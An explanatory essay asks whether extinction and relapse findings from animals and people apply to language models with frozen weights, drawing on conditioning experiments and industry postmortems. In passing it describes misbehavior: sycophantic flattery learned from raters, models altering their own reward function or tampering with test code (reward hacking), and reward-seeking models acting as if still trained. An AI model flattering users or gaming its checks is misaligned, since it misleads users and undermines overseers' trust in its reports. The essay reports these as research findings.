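# Do extinction and relapse findings from animals and people apply to AI models with frozen weights?

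## What are extinction and relapse, and what does it mean for weights to be frozen?

Extinction is the decline of a learned behavior when the reinforcement that maintained it no longer follows. Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more likely, such as a food pellet for a rat that presses a lever or points for a person who clicks a button. Researchers have studied extinction since Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs in the early twentieth century and have found it in mammals, birds, fish, amphibians, insects and molluscs. The behavior usually fades over many unrewarded attempts. It also tends to come back, sometimes weeks later, which psychologists call relapse.

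Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also owe part of their behavior to reward. During training, developers score a model's answers, and a program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In most AI models, these numbers no longer change after release, whereas a rat keeps learning throughout its life. A habit that is no longer rewarded fades in a rat and may later return, but the same may not happen in a model. Whether it does depends on what extinction does inside a learner and on which parts of an AI system can still change after release.

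### How a learned behavior fades and returns

A rat placed at one end of a straight alley with food at the other learns to run to the food. When the food is removed, the running declines over the following trials. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* uses this as a simple example of extinction.

In fear experiments, the experimenter sounds a tone and then gives the rat a mild shock, whatever the rat does, until the rat freezes at the tone alone. Psychologists call this Pavlovian conditioning, and they call learning from the consequences of one's own actions instrumental conditioning. Extinction of the fear response consists of sounding the tone repeatedly with no shock. Reward training of an AI model looks more like instrumental conditioning. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, discuss both kinds together because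 their behavioral effects are closely parallel, even though the brain mechanisms differ. The parallel matters because much of the best evidence on relapse comes from fear experiments.

Relapse takes four forms, which differ in what brings the behavior back.

Spontaneous recovery needs only the passage of time. Pavlov taught dogs to salivate at the sound of a metronome by following it with meat powder, then sounded the metronome without the powder until the salivation stopped. After a break of minutes to hours, the metronome made the dogs salivate again. He concluded that extinction could not be forgetting, since the dogs had evidently kept the memory. According to Anselme and Güntürkün, recovery grows with the length of the break and weakens each time the experimenter repeats extinction, though rats have still shown it after more than a hundred rounds. People also show spontaneous recovery.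 *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which university students shot at enemy vehicles in a computer game. The students clicked more than 100 times a minute while the shots worked and fewer than 20 times a minute by the end of extinction. When they returned 48 hours later, they clicked more than 40 times a minute.

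Renewal is the return of an extinguished behavior when an animal or person leaves the surroundings, or setting, where extinction took place. Psychologists call the setting the "context", but AI researchers use that word for something else. Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, taught rats that a ten-second sound meant a small drink of sugar water or alcohol, and counted how often the rats entered the drinking port during the sound. The test chambers differed in floor, walls and smell. After 19 training sessions, the rats had 12 extinction sessions, in which the sound played but no drink came. Of 23 rats trained in one chamber and put through extinction in another, 19 responded more on returning to the training chamber than in the extinction chamber.

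The same experiments show that renewal has limits. When training and extinction took place in the same chamber, moving the rats to a different one did not revive the response, and only 6 of 23 responded more there. When training and extinction took place in two different chambers, moving the rats to a third had a weak effect. Fifteen of 23 responded more there, but the average difference fell just short of statistical significance. Other laboratories have found renewal in both arrangements, so the safest reading is that returning to the place of learning is a strong trigger for renewal and merely leaving the place of extinction is a weaker one.

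Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished behavior after the learner is exposed to the original reinforcer again. Anselme and Güntürkün describe rats that learned to work for cocaine injections and stopped when the cocaine was no longer given. After a single injection, they started working again. Anselme and Güntürkün compare this to an ex-smoker who smokes one cigarette and goes back to chain smoking.

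Resurgence is the return of an extinguished behavior when a newer, alternative behavior earns less reinforcement or none. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues cite an experiment by Ritchey and others in which adults pressed on-screen buttons for points they could exchange for money. At first, people pressed one button more than 100 times a minute. The experimenters then stopped giving points for that button and gave them for a second one instead, and presses on the first fell to zero. When the second button stopped earning points too, people went back to pressing the first about 40 times a minute, although it had earned them nothing for some time.

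Behavior that was reinforced only some of the time lasts longer once reinforcement stops than behavior that was reinforced every time. This is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. After the food ends, rats that got food at random for some of their lever presses keep pressing longer than rats that got food for every press, even when the two groups had pressed at the same rate beforehand. One common explanation is that the partly rewarded animals learned during training to tolerate unrewarded presses. Anselme and Güntürkün add that such persistence makes sense in the wild, where a leopard succeeds in only 14 to 38 percent of its hunts.

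When drug rewards become available again after extinction, animals usually take up the old behavior faster than they first learned it, according to *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, a review of mostly rodent research by Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026). Psychologists call the faster relearning of something that seemed lost "savings". Savings differs from the four kinds of relapse because the reward has actually returned, but like them it suggests that some of the first learning remains after the behavior stops.

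### An experiment that combines two kinds of relapse

Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues tested 80 students at the National University of Mexico to find out what happens when two triggers for relapse occur together. The students played a game in which they defended Andalusia against enemy planes by clicking on-screen keys. In the first 12 trials, one key was available, and clicking it destroyed the plane after an unpredictable delay of one to three seconds. In the next 24 trials, that key no longer worked and a second key did. Clicks on the first key fell and clicks on the second rose, equally in all groups.

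The researchers then tested four groups of 20 in four trials of four seconds each. The first group continued immediately with the second key still working, so nothing changed. The second took the same test after a 48-hour gap, to check for spontaneous recovery. The third continued immediately but with the second key now disabled too, to check for resurgence. The fourth had both the 48-hour gap and the disabled second key.

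Averaged over the test, clicking on the first key returned in every group except the one for which nothing had changed. The group with both triggers clicked it 19.7 times a minute, significantly more than any other group. The rates of the two single-trigger groups add up to 21.6, which was not significantly different from 19.7. The authors conclude that the effects of the two triggers add together.

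That conclusion deserves some caution, because failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and the researchers chose their sample size to detect large effects. They also say that other reward rates or gaps might have given a different result. In experiments by Ritchey and colleagues, resurgence combined with a return to the training setting produced more responding than the sum of the two separate effects.

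The group tested for resurgence alone showed no reliable rise on the first test trial. The authors' explanation is that participants had to discover during that trial that the second key no longer worked. Resurgence depends on the learner noticing a loss, so it takes a little time to appear.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known formal rule for learning of this kind in 1972. Under the rule, a learner changes its expectation in proportion to how wrong it was:

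new strength = old strength + learning rate × (outcome received − outcome expected)

"Strength" is how much of the outcome the learner expects when a cue appears, and a stronger expectation produces a stronger response. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single surprise moves the expectation. If the outcome is exactly what the learner expected, the strength stays the same.

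Suppose a rat has fully learned that a tone means a shock, so the strength of the association is 100. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) uses a learning rate of 0.3 in its basic simulations, and this example does the same. When the tone sounds without a shock, the rat expects 100 and receives 0, a gap of −100. The strength changes by 0.3 times the gap, or −30, and falls to 70. On the next trial the gap is −70, so the strength falls by 21 to 49. The third trial takes it to about 34. Each trial without a shock removes 30 percent of the remaining strength, so after *n* trials the strength is 100 × 0.7ⁿ, which is under 3 after ten trials.

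The rule describes fading well enough, but it keeps only one number for the tone, its strength. At a strength of 34, the rule treats a rat that once fully expected a shock the same as a rat that only ever learned a little. When the strength reaches zero, the learner is back where it was before training. Time in the home cage involves no trials, so it cannot change the strength. The calculation also leaves out changes of walls or smell. A shock without the tone teaches the rat nothing about the tone, because the rule updates only the cues that are present. Under this rule, extinction erases the learning, so nothing is left that could relapse.

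The simple rule also wrongly predicts that extinction is faster after partial reinforcement, when in real animals it is slower. If the tone brings a shock only half of the time, its strength hovers around 50, so under the rule extinction starts from 50 and reaches any given level about two trials sooner than it would from 100.

Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) say in *The computational nature of memory modification* that the Rescorla-Wagner model's main weakness is its prediction that extinction is unlearning, which is widely accepted to be wrong. Paskewitz and colleagues think this judgment is too quick, because it applies only to a version of the model in which the learner notices the tone and ignores everything around it. The original Rescorla-Wagner paper already treated the setting as a cue, and the model adds up the strengths of all the cues present.

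The table below uses the same tone and learning rate. In the last three columns, extinction takes place in a new setting, which starts with a strength of zero and receives its own share of every correction.

| Trials without shock | Tone, if it is the only cue | Tone, with the setting as a second cue | The setting | Shock expected from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | −30 | 40 |
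| 2 | 49 | 58 | −42 | 16 |
| 3 | 34 | 53 | −47 | 6 |
| Many | 0 | 50 | −50 | 0 |

With two cues, the tone and the setting, the fear disappears while the tone keeps half of its strength. The tone is at 50, but the setting has become a safety signal at −50, so the two cancel. In a different setting, the −50 no longer applies, and the tone alone produces an expectation of 50, which is renewal. An unannounced shock in the extinction setting raises the setting from −50 to −20, so the next tone there produces an expectation of 30, which is reinstatement.

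Explaining spontaneous recovery requires an extra assumption, since the setting does not change. Paskewitz and colleagues assume that negative strengths decay with time and positive ones do not. An experiment by Hendersen gives some independent support for this. Animals learned that some cues meant shock and another meant safety. After 35 days they feared a shock cue as much as after one day, but the safety cue calmed them less.

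The researchers who proposed the extended rule acknowledge that it has gaps too. If two cues are extinguished at different times in the same animal, the one extinguished earlier recovers more. A single fading safety signal cannot produce that difference, because it would affect both cues equally. The rule also implies that presenting two extinguished cues together should drive unlearning further and reduce relapse. Rescorla found this in an animal experiment, but *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* (Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier, 2025) reports tests of two such procedures in people that found no reduction in recovery, and one procedure increased it.

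### Bouton's account: a second memory that belongs to its setting

To explain relapse, the psychologist Mark Bouton proposes that extinction leaves the original memory in place and creates a second one that competes with it. After training and extinction, a rat has one memory of the tone being followed by a shock and another of it being followed by nothing. The tone is now ambiguous, like a word with two meanings, and the surroundings determine which meaning applies. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* likewise describes the brain as inhibiting the fear memory rather than erasing it.

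Animals can recall the original memory almost anywhere, while the extinction memory depends on the setting in which they acquired it. Leaving that setting should therefore revive the behavior, even if the animal goes somewhere new instead of back to the place of training. The evidence only partly supports this, since Khoo and colleagues found a strong effect when animals returned to the training chamber and at best a weak one when they went to a third chamber. Extinction in several settings should also prevent relapse better than extinction in one, and experiments have confirmed this in animals and in exposure therapy.

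Bouton's idea of a setting includes more than physical surroundings. Time is part of it, so a learner that returns a month after extinction is in a different temporal setting. The setting also includes whether the reinforcer was recently present and whether some alternative behavior is being rewarded. On this view, all four kinds of relapse are versions of renewal, and changing two parts of the setting at once should bring back more behavior than changing one. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues interpret their result this way, because the students lost the reward for the second key and changed their temporal setting together.

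Gershman and colleagues object that nobody has settled what makes up a setting or when a new one begins. If any change after which behavior returns can count as a new setting, the account is so broad that it explains every relapse after the fact and rules out very little in advance.

### The latent-cause account: a new situation has begun

Gershman and colleagues try to answer their own objection by having the learner infer from its observations when a new situation has begun. They call the situation, which the learner never observes directly, a latent cause. On each trial, the learner weighs whether an old cause is active again or a new one has taken over. It assumes that few causes are more likely than many, and that events close together in time probably share a cause. For each cause, the learner keeps a separate strength for the tone, which it updates with a rule almost identical to Rescorla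 and Wagner's.

In this process, extinction begins after a rat has heard a few tones, each followed by a shock. It then hears a series of tones with no shock. The old cause predicts these badly, so the rat infers a new, safe cause and starts a new record for it. The rat's fear falls because it becomes surer that the safe cause is at work. Most of the correction goes to the new record, and the old one stays largely unchanged.

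Song, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* what should bring the fear back. A shock on its own is evidence that the dangerous cause has returned, so the fear returns too, which is called reinstatement. Fear should also return after a long delay, which is called spontaneous recovery. One day after extinction, the safe cause is much more recent than the dangerous one and so more likely to be still at work. After a month the two are almost equally distant, and the rat can no longer tell which to expect. Data from an earlier experiment by Gershman and others fit this pattern. Rats were given three pairings of tone and shock, and a day later 24 tones without shock. After another 24 hours they showed no significant return of fear, but thirty days later they froze significantly more than at the end of extinction.

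The account also implies that if a learner starts a new record because the change is abrupt, a gradual change should keep it on the old record and weaken that record itself. Bouton's account does not obviously imply this. The same experiment tested the idea. One group of rats had shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 of the 24, so the shocks thinned out. Another group had shocks with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they came closer together. Both groups then had nine tones without shock. Fear returned much less in the group whose shocks had thinned out, both after 30 days and after unannounced shocks. Song and colleagues report that other researchers have replicated the benefit of gradual extinction in people.

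The model's fit is less impressive than it first looks, because Song and colleagues had to add several assumptions to the original latent-cause model to explain the difference between the two groups that had shocks during extinction. For example, they assumed that rats settle on a single interpretation of events between sessions and tend to repeat what they did on the previous trial. The researchers also tuned the parameters to match the results, and the model reproduces the order of the groups but not the actual amounts of freezing. The experimental finding doesn't depend on the model, and it is more useful for the question of AI models because a developer can control how abruptly training changes.

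According to both Bouton's account and the latent-cause account, ordinary, abrupt extinction leaves most of the original learning intact. Anselme and Güntürkün give a reason why evolution would favor this. A flower without nectar today may have nectar next week, and an animal that had lost what it knew about the flower would have to learn it again.

### Relapse after exposure therapy

Practical interest in relapse comes largely from therapy. Exposure therapy, a standard treatment for phobias and other anxiety disorders, uses extinction. The patient repeatedly faces the thing they fear without the harm they expect, until the fear subsides. Anselme and Güntürkün put the share of patients who benefit at first and later relapse at about 19 to 62 percent.

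That range pools several studies, so it is not an estimate of a single rate. One of the four references Anselme and Güntürkün cite for it is a study of foraging bumblebees, apparently because of a numbering error. *Heart Rate Variability Predicts Therapy Outcome in Anxiety Disorders* gives the same range with different references and applies it to successfully treated patients with "some degree" of return of fear. That would include both a patient who feels uneasy around spiders again and one who has gone back to avoiding the cellar. The figures support the claim that relapse after extinction is common outside the laboratory, but they do not show how severe it usually is or which of the four kinds is involved. Anselme and Güntürkün do attribute many relapses to patients meeting the feared thing in surroundings unlike the clinic.

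### What changes in an AI model, and when

A language model is a neural network, a large calculation that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights are the numbers in that calculation, billions of them in a large model, and they determine what the model produces for a given input.

Training sets the weights. A program compares the model's output with a target, or scores it with a reward signal, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. This is closely related to Rescorla and Wagner's rule, since both correct stored numbers in proportion to an error, and the same family of ideas underlies much of machine learning. A reward score is the nearest thing in AI to reinforcement because it can make a kind of output more likely.

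Running a trained model, unlike training it, does not change its weights. The computer only reads them to calculate an answer. Weights that stay fixed while the model is in use are called frozen weights, and companies normally run the models they release this way. In the worked example, this corresponds to a learning rate of zero, so the value of 100 does not change.

The context window is the text a model reads when producing its next output: its instructions, the conversation so far and anything the system has retrieved for it. It grows as a conversation goes on, so a model with frozen weights can behave differently at the end than at the start. AI researchers call this change in-context learning.

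Saved memory is a set of notes or records that a system keeps outside the model and places in the context window in later sessions. Information from Monday's conversation can therefore affect Friday's, even though the weights have not changed.

Retraining means changing the weights again after release, for instance to fix a fault or train on new data. Developers often retrain a copy and release it as a new version, so users may see the switch to a different model as a change in the behavior of one assistant.

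Artificial networks can show relapse while their weights are still changing. Anselme and Güntürkün describe a simulation in which a network steered an imaginary animal around a platform, learned a task in one setting and underwent extinction in another. When it returned to the first setting, it showed renewal, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The network was trained with experience replay, which means it stored past experiences and went through them again. Without replay, the renewal disappeared. Renewal therefore does not need a biological brain, but in this simulation it did need a network that was learning and had a way to keep the old experience alongside the new.

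### What extinction needs

Three conditions have to hold before extinction can happen in any learner.

Extinction requires the learner to experience the absence of the expected outcome, so time away from the situation is not enough. In an experiment by Quirk that Paskewitz and colleagues describe, rats spent up to 14 days in their home cages after extinction, and the longer they had been away, the more afraid they were when they returned. Avoidance prevents extinction for the same reason. Someone who never goes down to the cellar never finds out that nothing happens there, and Anselme and Güntürkün report that adults who had relied on avoiding a feared object showed a strong return of fear once they could no longer avoid it. The learner does not always have to repeat the old behavior, though. Goodman and Packard (2015), in *The Memory System Engaged During Acquisition*, discuss a procedure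 in which researchers confine a rat to a place where it used to find food and leave the place empty. This is typically enough to extinguish the rat's learned route through a maze, even though the rat does not run it again. The equivalent condition for an AI model is that it receives information about the missing reward in some form.

For extinction to occur, something in the learner has to change. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the strength of a cue changes. In Bouton's account, the learner forms a new memory, and in the latent-cause account, it forms a record for a new situation. *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* reports that extinction in animals depends on the brain making new proteins and new messenger RNA, which researchers believe support changes in the connections between nerve cells. Frozen weights cannot change, so any change in a deployed model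 has to happen in its context window or saved memory, or wait for retraining.

To count as extinction, a drop in behavior has to last beyond the session. If it ended with the session, it would make little sense to call the behavior's return a relapse. Even in animals, the change lasts only to a degree. The rats that heard 24 tones without shock were still calm a day later, but much of their fear had returned after a month.

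## Does a frozen model lose a behavior that is no longer rewarded?

Suppose the people who scored a model's answers during training preferred flattering ones, and the model now praises the user's work in 30 percent of its replies to a certain prompt. After release, nobody scores the replies. A rat would gradually stop doing something that was no longer rewarded, but a model with frozen weights should keep flattering the user 30 percent of the time, because nothing that happens after a reply changes its weights.

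### The fixed-function argument

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes this process in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Over a whole reply, the probability of an output *y* can be written as

P(y | x, θ, s)

Here *x* is the whole input, meaning everything in the context window. The Greek letter θ stands for the weights, and *s* for the software and settings that run the model, including the way the program picks words. The formula has no term for how often the model has run before or for what followed its earlier replies. If *x*, θ and *s* are the same on the first call and the millionth, then

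P(y | x, θ, s) on call 1 = P(y | x, θ, s) on call 1,000,000

Individual replies still vary, because the model picks words at random. In 1,000 replies, the expected number of flattering ones is 300, and about 95 percent of such batches will contain between 272 and 328. This range is the same after a million uses as on the day of release. The proportion varies much more in small batches. In 20 replies the expected number is 6, but about one batch in nine contains 3 or fewer. A user who counted 6 on Monday and 3 on Friday could easily conclude that the habit was fading. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from 30 to 25 percent, a tester needs roughly 1,250 replies from each date.

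The argument is nearly true by definition, but it applies only if the input stays the same, which is rare in real use. A model may flatter less on the tenth turn of a conversation than on the first, for example after the user complains about it. This is consistent with the formula because the input *x* has changed. Under the formula, however, a long run of unrewarded replies in other people's conversations cannot make the model flatter less in a new conversation that begins with the same text.

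### What can look like decay

A company that tracks flattery across all its users might still see it become less common. If the weights are frozen, the decline must come from a change in *x* or *s*, or from a switch to a different model.

A frozen model can show a behavior less often because the mix of prompts changes. For example, a model might flatter in 30 percent of replies when users ask for feedback on their own writing and in 5 percent when they ask factual questions. If feedback requests are 60 percent of prompts, the overall rate is 20 percent. If their share drops to 20 percent because many new users arrive with factual questions, the overall rate drops to 10 percent, even though the model responds to every prompt exactly as before.

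The developer can change the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Adding a request for short answers could remove much of the praise, even if the request doesn't mention praise.

Sampling settings also affect how often a frozen model flatters. One of them, temperature, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program picks a word. Suppose, for simplicity, that the flattery depends on a single word, and that the flattering word has a 30 percent probability and the neutral one 70 percent. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both numbers and rescales them to total 100 percent, which leaves the flattering word at about 16 percent. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the more likely word, so the flattery disappears.

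Server faults can distort the output without anyone deciding to change anything. Finally, the company may serve a different model under the same name. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that some ChatGPT subscribers get 160 messages every three hours from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, and then receive replies from a smaller "mini" model while the interface still shows the old name. Vaughan is a blogger summarizing OpenAI's help pages, so the details need checking against those pages. If he is right, a user could see ability drop suddenly in the afternoon and recover fully by the evening, with no learning involved.

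### What developers found when users reported decline

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in its servers. The first sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The system also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

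The other two faults affected how the model chose words. One occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions. The other sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. In the one-word example above, that fault would make a behavior that occurs 30 percent of the time occur every time while the fault was active. It also depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. *s* was therefore changing from call to call while the weights stayed the same.

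A second round of complaints, in the spring of 2026, had different causes. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lists three changes to its products:

- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10.
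- On April 16, it added a system prompt line that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the line four days later.

Only the last of these changes has a measured drop in quality. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the new line, but two models scored 3 percent lower on one test in a broader set. The company says that the layer that runs the model was unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the underlying weights were too. Because each change reached different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a general, uneven decline.

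OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, and found no single large cause. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), part of the explanation was that people were using the tool differently. More sessions had grown so long that the system had to replace the conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each replacement. Users were also connecting more outside tools. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a word-selection bug that made replies switch language mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

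Both companies investigated themselves, and outsiders cannot confirm that the weights stayed the same. The complaints were also about the general quality of the answers, and nobody measured whether a once-rewarded habit was fading. The cases do show that a frozen model can seem to decline for weeks, and that its developer may struggle to find out why. Someone who suspects that a model is losing a habit can test this by sending the same prompts, with the same settings, to the same dated version of the model, and collecting enough replies to rule out chance.

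### The extinction test

Animal researchers often withhold reward even when they aren't studying extinction. They do it to test what an animal has already learned, because giving it food during the test would teach it something new.

In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats learned two actions, one that earned grain pellets and one that earned sucrose pellets. The researchers then let each rat eat one of the foods freely for an hour so that it would want that food less. Immediately afterwards, the rat could perform both actions for ten minutes, but neither earned anything. A rat that favors the action for the other food must be using its memory of which action earns which food. A rat that performs both equally is probably acting out of habit.

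An animal goes on learning during a test without the expected outcome, so a long test would reduce the behavior it was meant to measure. In *Distinct neuronal populations contribute to trace conditioning and extinction learning*, researchers trained mice to respond to a signal. In the last training session, seven of the mice responded on 68.9 percent of trials. In trials 21 to 40 of a single session without the expected outcome, all nine mice averaged 47.8 percent.

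Researchers deal with this partly by keeping tests short. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes experiments in which people learned to avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist. The experimenters disconnected the wire to one wrist and told the participants. They then secretly stopped the shocks to the other wrist too and ran only nine test trials, too few for most people to work out that no shocks were coming.

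Researchers can also measure the learning. The mice in *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* had a ten-minute session in which pressing a lever no longer earned sugar water. The researchers calculated an extinction index by dividing the later response rate by the sum of the earlier and later rates. A mouse that pressed equally often at both points would score 0.5, and one that stopped pressing would score close to zero.

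A frozen model given the same prompt repeatedly in separate conversations would score 0.5 on average, however long the test went on. For such a model, ordinary use after release is an extinction test that does not weaken the behavior it measures. The model's developer can ask the same question a million times, whereas the shock experimenters stopped at nine trials.

### Whether a trained model still needs reward

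The rat test distinguishes an animal working for a particular food from one acting out of habit. AI researchers disagree about a similar question in models, and the answer affects what a model might do when nobody is scoring it.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes a model during training but need not become something the model wants. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot led it to pick up the trash, but does not make the robot care about the button. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, and he does not expect training to produce such agents by default. On his view, the trained robot keeps putting trash away after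 someone removes the button. A flattering model likewise keeps flattering, because the tendency is now part of its weights.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that a model that understands its situation well will usually score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should tend to favor the first approach. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the rater will like. Steve Byrnes replied that reward and task completion occur together in the early examples, so a learner could learn to pursue either one, and that other pressures in training might preserve a goal that scores slightly lower.

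The disagreement is partly about which training methods are meant. Turner later limited his claim to methods that adjust a model's tendencies directly from the reward, without using a learned model of the world to plan ahead. The writer Gwern, whose objection comes up in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

The evidence so far is thin. In a later essay, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude toward altering its own reward function, which it did in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner sees this as support for his view, but acknowledges that the experiment tests only tampering, and that a model could choose its answers for the sake of reward without altering the scoring system. He also withdraws one of his original arguments, which assumed that a learner would know nothing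 about reward early in training. Language models read a great deal about reward before anyone starts scoring them, so they may already have thoughts about it that training could strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it on its own.

One reply to *2025 era reward hacking*, the forum version of that essay, takes a middle position. The commenter says that recent models seem to want to "solve the task", but that they treat the task as something closer to what earned reward than to what people intended. For example, some tamper with the code that tests their work.

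If a model does pursue reward, its behavior after release is hard to predict. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says it is quite plausible that such a model would act as though it were still in training, because it can't rule out that it is. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also says the model would more likely than not behave similarly before and after release. In that case, the model would keep flattering at 30 percent, as Turner also predicts.

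The two views lead to different predictions when the model sees signs that no reward is coming. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a model that knows its developers do not train it during use and sees that its own work has transformed its surroundings. The model might still consider training possible, fall back on other motives, or begin to reflect on what it wants, with unpredictable results. The essay also suggests that developers could redirect such a model by describing a new scoring rule in the prompt, if the model had learned to trust such descriptions. On Turner's view, a sentence about scoring might still change the output, as any change in the input can, but there is no particular reason for it to remove the flattery.

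Even a reward-seeking model needs signs in its context window that reward has stopped. A rat that presses a lever for nothing finds an empty food tray. A language model usually sees no such change, because during training a separate program uses the score to adjust the weights, and the score does not appear in the text the model reads. A prompt without a score therefore looks the same before and after release. The model may know from its training that companies rarely score conversations after release, but that knowledge is stored in the frozen weights, so it affects the first conversation as much as the millionth.

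Suppose a reward-seeking model flatters the user in 30 percent of replies under the usual prompt, and in 10 percent when the developer adds a sentence stating that nobody will score the conversation. The rate would drop in the first conversation with that sentence, with no unrewarded replies beforehand. If the developer then deleted the sentence, the rate would immediately return to 30 percent in new conversations.

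## Can a frozen model learn from its context window that a behavior no longer pays?

A frozen model can move away from a choice that is no longer rewarded, as long as the text it reads includes the outcomes. That text normally doesn't include training scores, but a developer can write each outcome into the context window, for example "Trial 12: you chose E and lost 100 coins". The input then changes after every attempt, so the output can change too.

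A fixed rule can produce changing behavior. Someone who always follows the rule "repeat the last choice if it won, otherwise try the other one" will act differently after a loss than after a win. Whether a frozen model can learn from its context window that a behavior is no longer rewarded depends on the rule that training built into its weights.

### How training builds a learning procedure into fixed weights

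A clear demonstration comes from researchers at the AI company DeepMind, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. They used a small recurrent network, which feeds part of its own activity back into itself at the next step and so has a short-term memory. The network played a game with two slot machines. Each machine paid out with its own probability, and a game lasted 100 plays. Training went as follows:

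1. A program drew new odds for both machines, each anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, and cleared the network's activity.
2. On each play, the network received its last choice, the reward that choice had brought and the number of the play. It then chose a machine.
3. The training program used the same rewards to adjust the weights, so that higher totals became more likely.
4. The program repeated this for 20,000 games.

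No single habit does well in all of these games. A network that always chose the left machine would win half its plays on average, while a player who knew the better machine in advance would win two-thirds. To get close to two-thirds, a network has to try both machines and settle on the one that pays more, so training pushes the weights toward a procedure that does this.

The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new games. Its activity *h* still changed from play to play:

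hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, last choice, last reward; θ)

The weights θ are constant here, but *h* depends on everything that has happened in the game. The frozen network lost less through bad choices than Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each machine with a probability equal to its chance of being the better one. It did worse than the optimal strategy. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical configuration probably did worse. A network trained without the reward as an input performed at chance.

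Training of this kind does little to teach a network to detect when rewards stop, because the odds never changed within a game. An ideal player who is certain that the odds are constant would be slow to notice. If every payout probability is equally likely at the start, the best estimate of it after some plays is (wins + 1) / (plays + 2). After 50 wins in a row, the estimate is 51/52, or 98 percent. If the machine then never pays again, the estimate does not fall below 50 percent, the estimate for an untried machine, until the 51st miss. A player who compared only these two estimates would keep playing for 50 plays after the machine stopped paying.

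A learner can notice a change in the odds sooner only if it expects that the odds can change. Training can build in that expectation if the odds change during the training games.

### Fast and slow learning in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, trained both networks and mice on a task with changing rewards. Thirsty mice licked a spout on the left or the right for water. One spout was more likely to provide water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without any signal. The networks' weights could change only between sessions of 500 trials. After training, the networks followed changes in the better side within a session using their activity alone.

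The researchers then tested whether mice also rely on two kinds of learning. They focused on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that tracks how much options are worth. In five mice, they used light to block an enzyme that nerve cells need to strengthen their connections. The light came on for three seconds after every choice in 30 daily sessions. For the first five days, these mice did as well as five control mice. After that, they fell behind because they were slower to learn to base their choices on recent rewards.

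Blocking the same enzyme in five mice that had already mastered the task made no detectable difference, and they still shifted toward the better side within a session. Silencing the region's activity on about 13 percent of trials, however, made the mice largely stop using past rewards on those trials and fall back on a preference for one side. Their use of past rewards mostly recovered on the following trials.

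This closely parallels a frozen network, in that strengthening connections built the skill over weeks and neural activity carried it out from trial to trial. But the researchers blocked only one form of change in one brain region, and they say that other forms, such as short-lived changes in how much transmitter a cell releases, might still contribute. The mice were also choosing between two sources that could both still give water. Lasting extinction in animals seems to need physical change in the brain, and this experiment does not show that activity alone could produce it.

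### Reward in the context window of a language model

Developers train language models mostly to predict text and add reward training later. Few models have been trained on as many as 20,000 slot-machine games, but many can improve from rewards that appear in their context window. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

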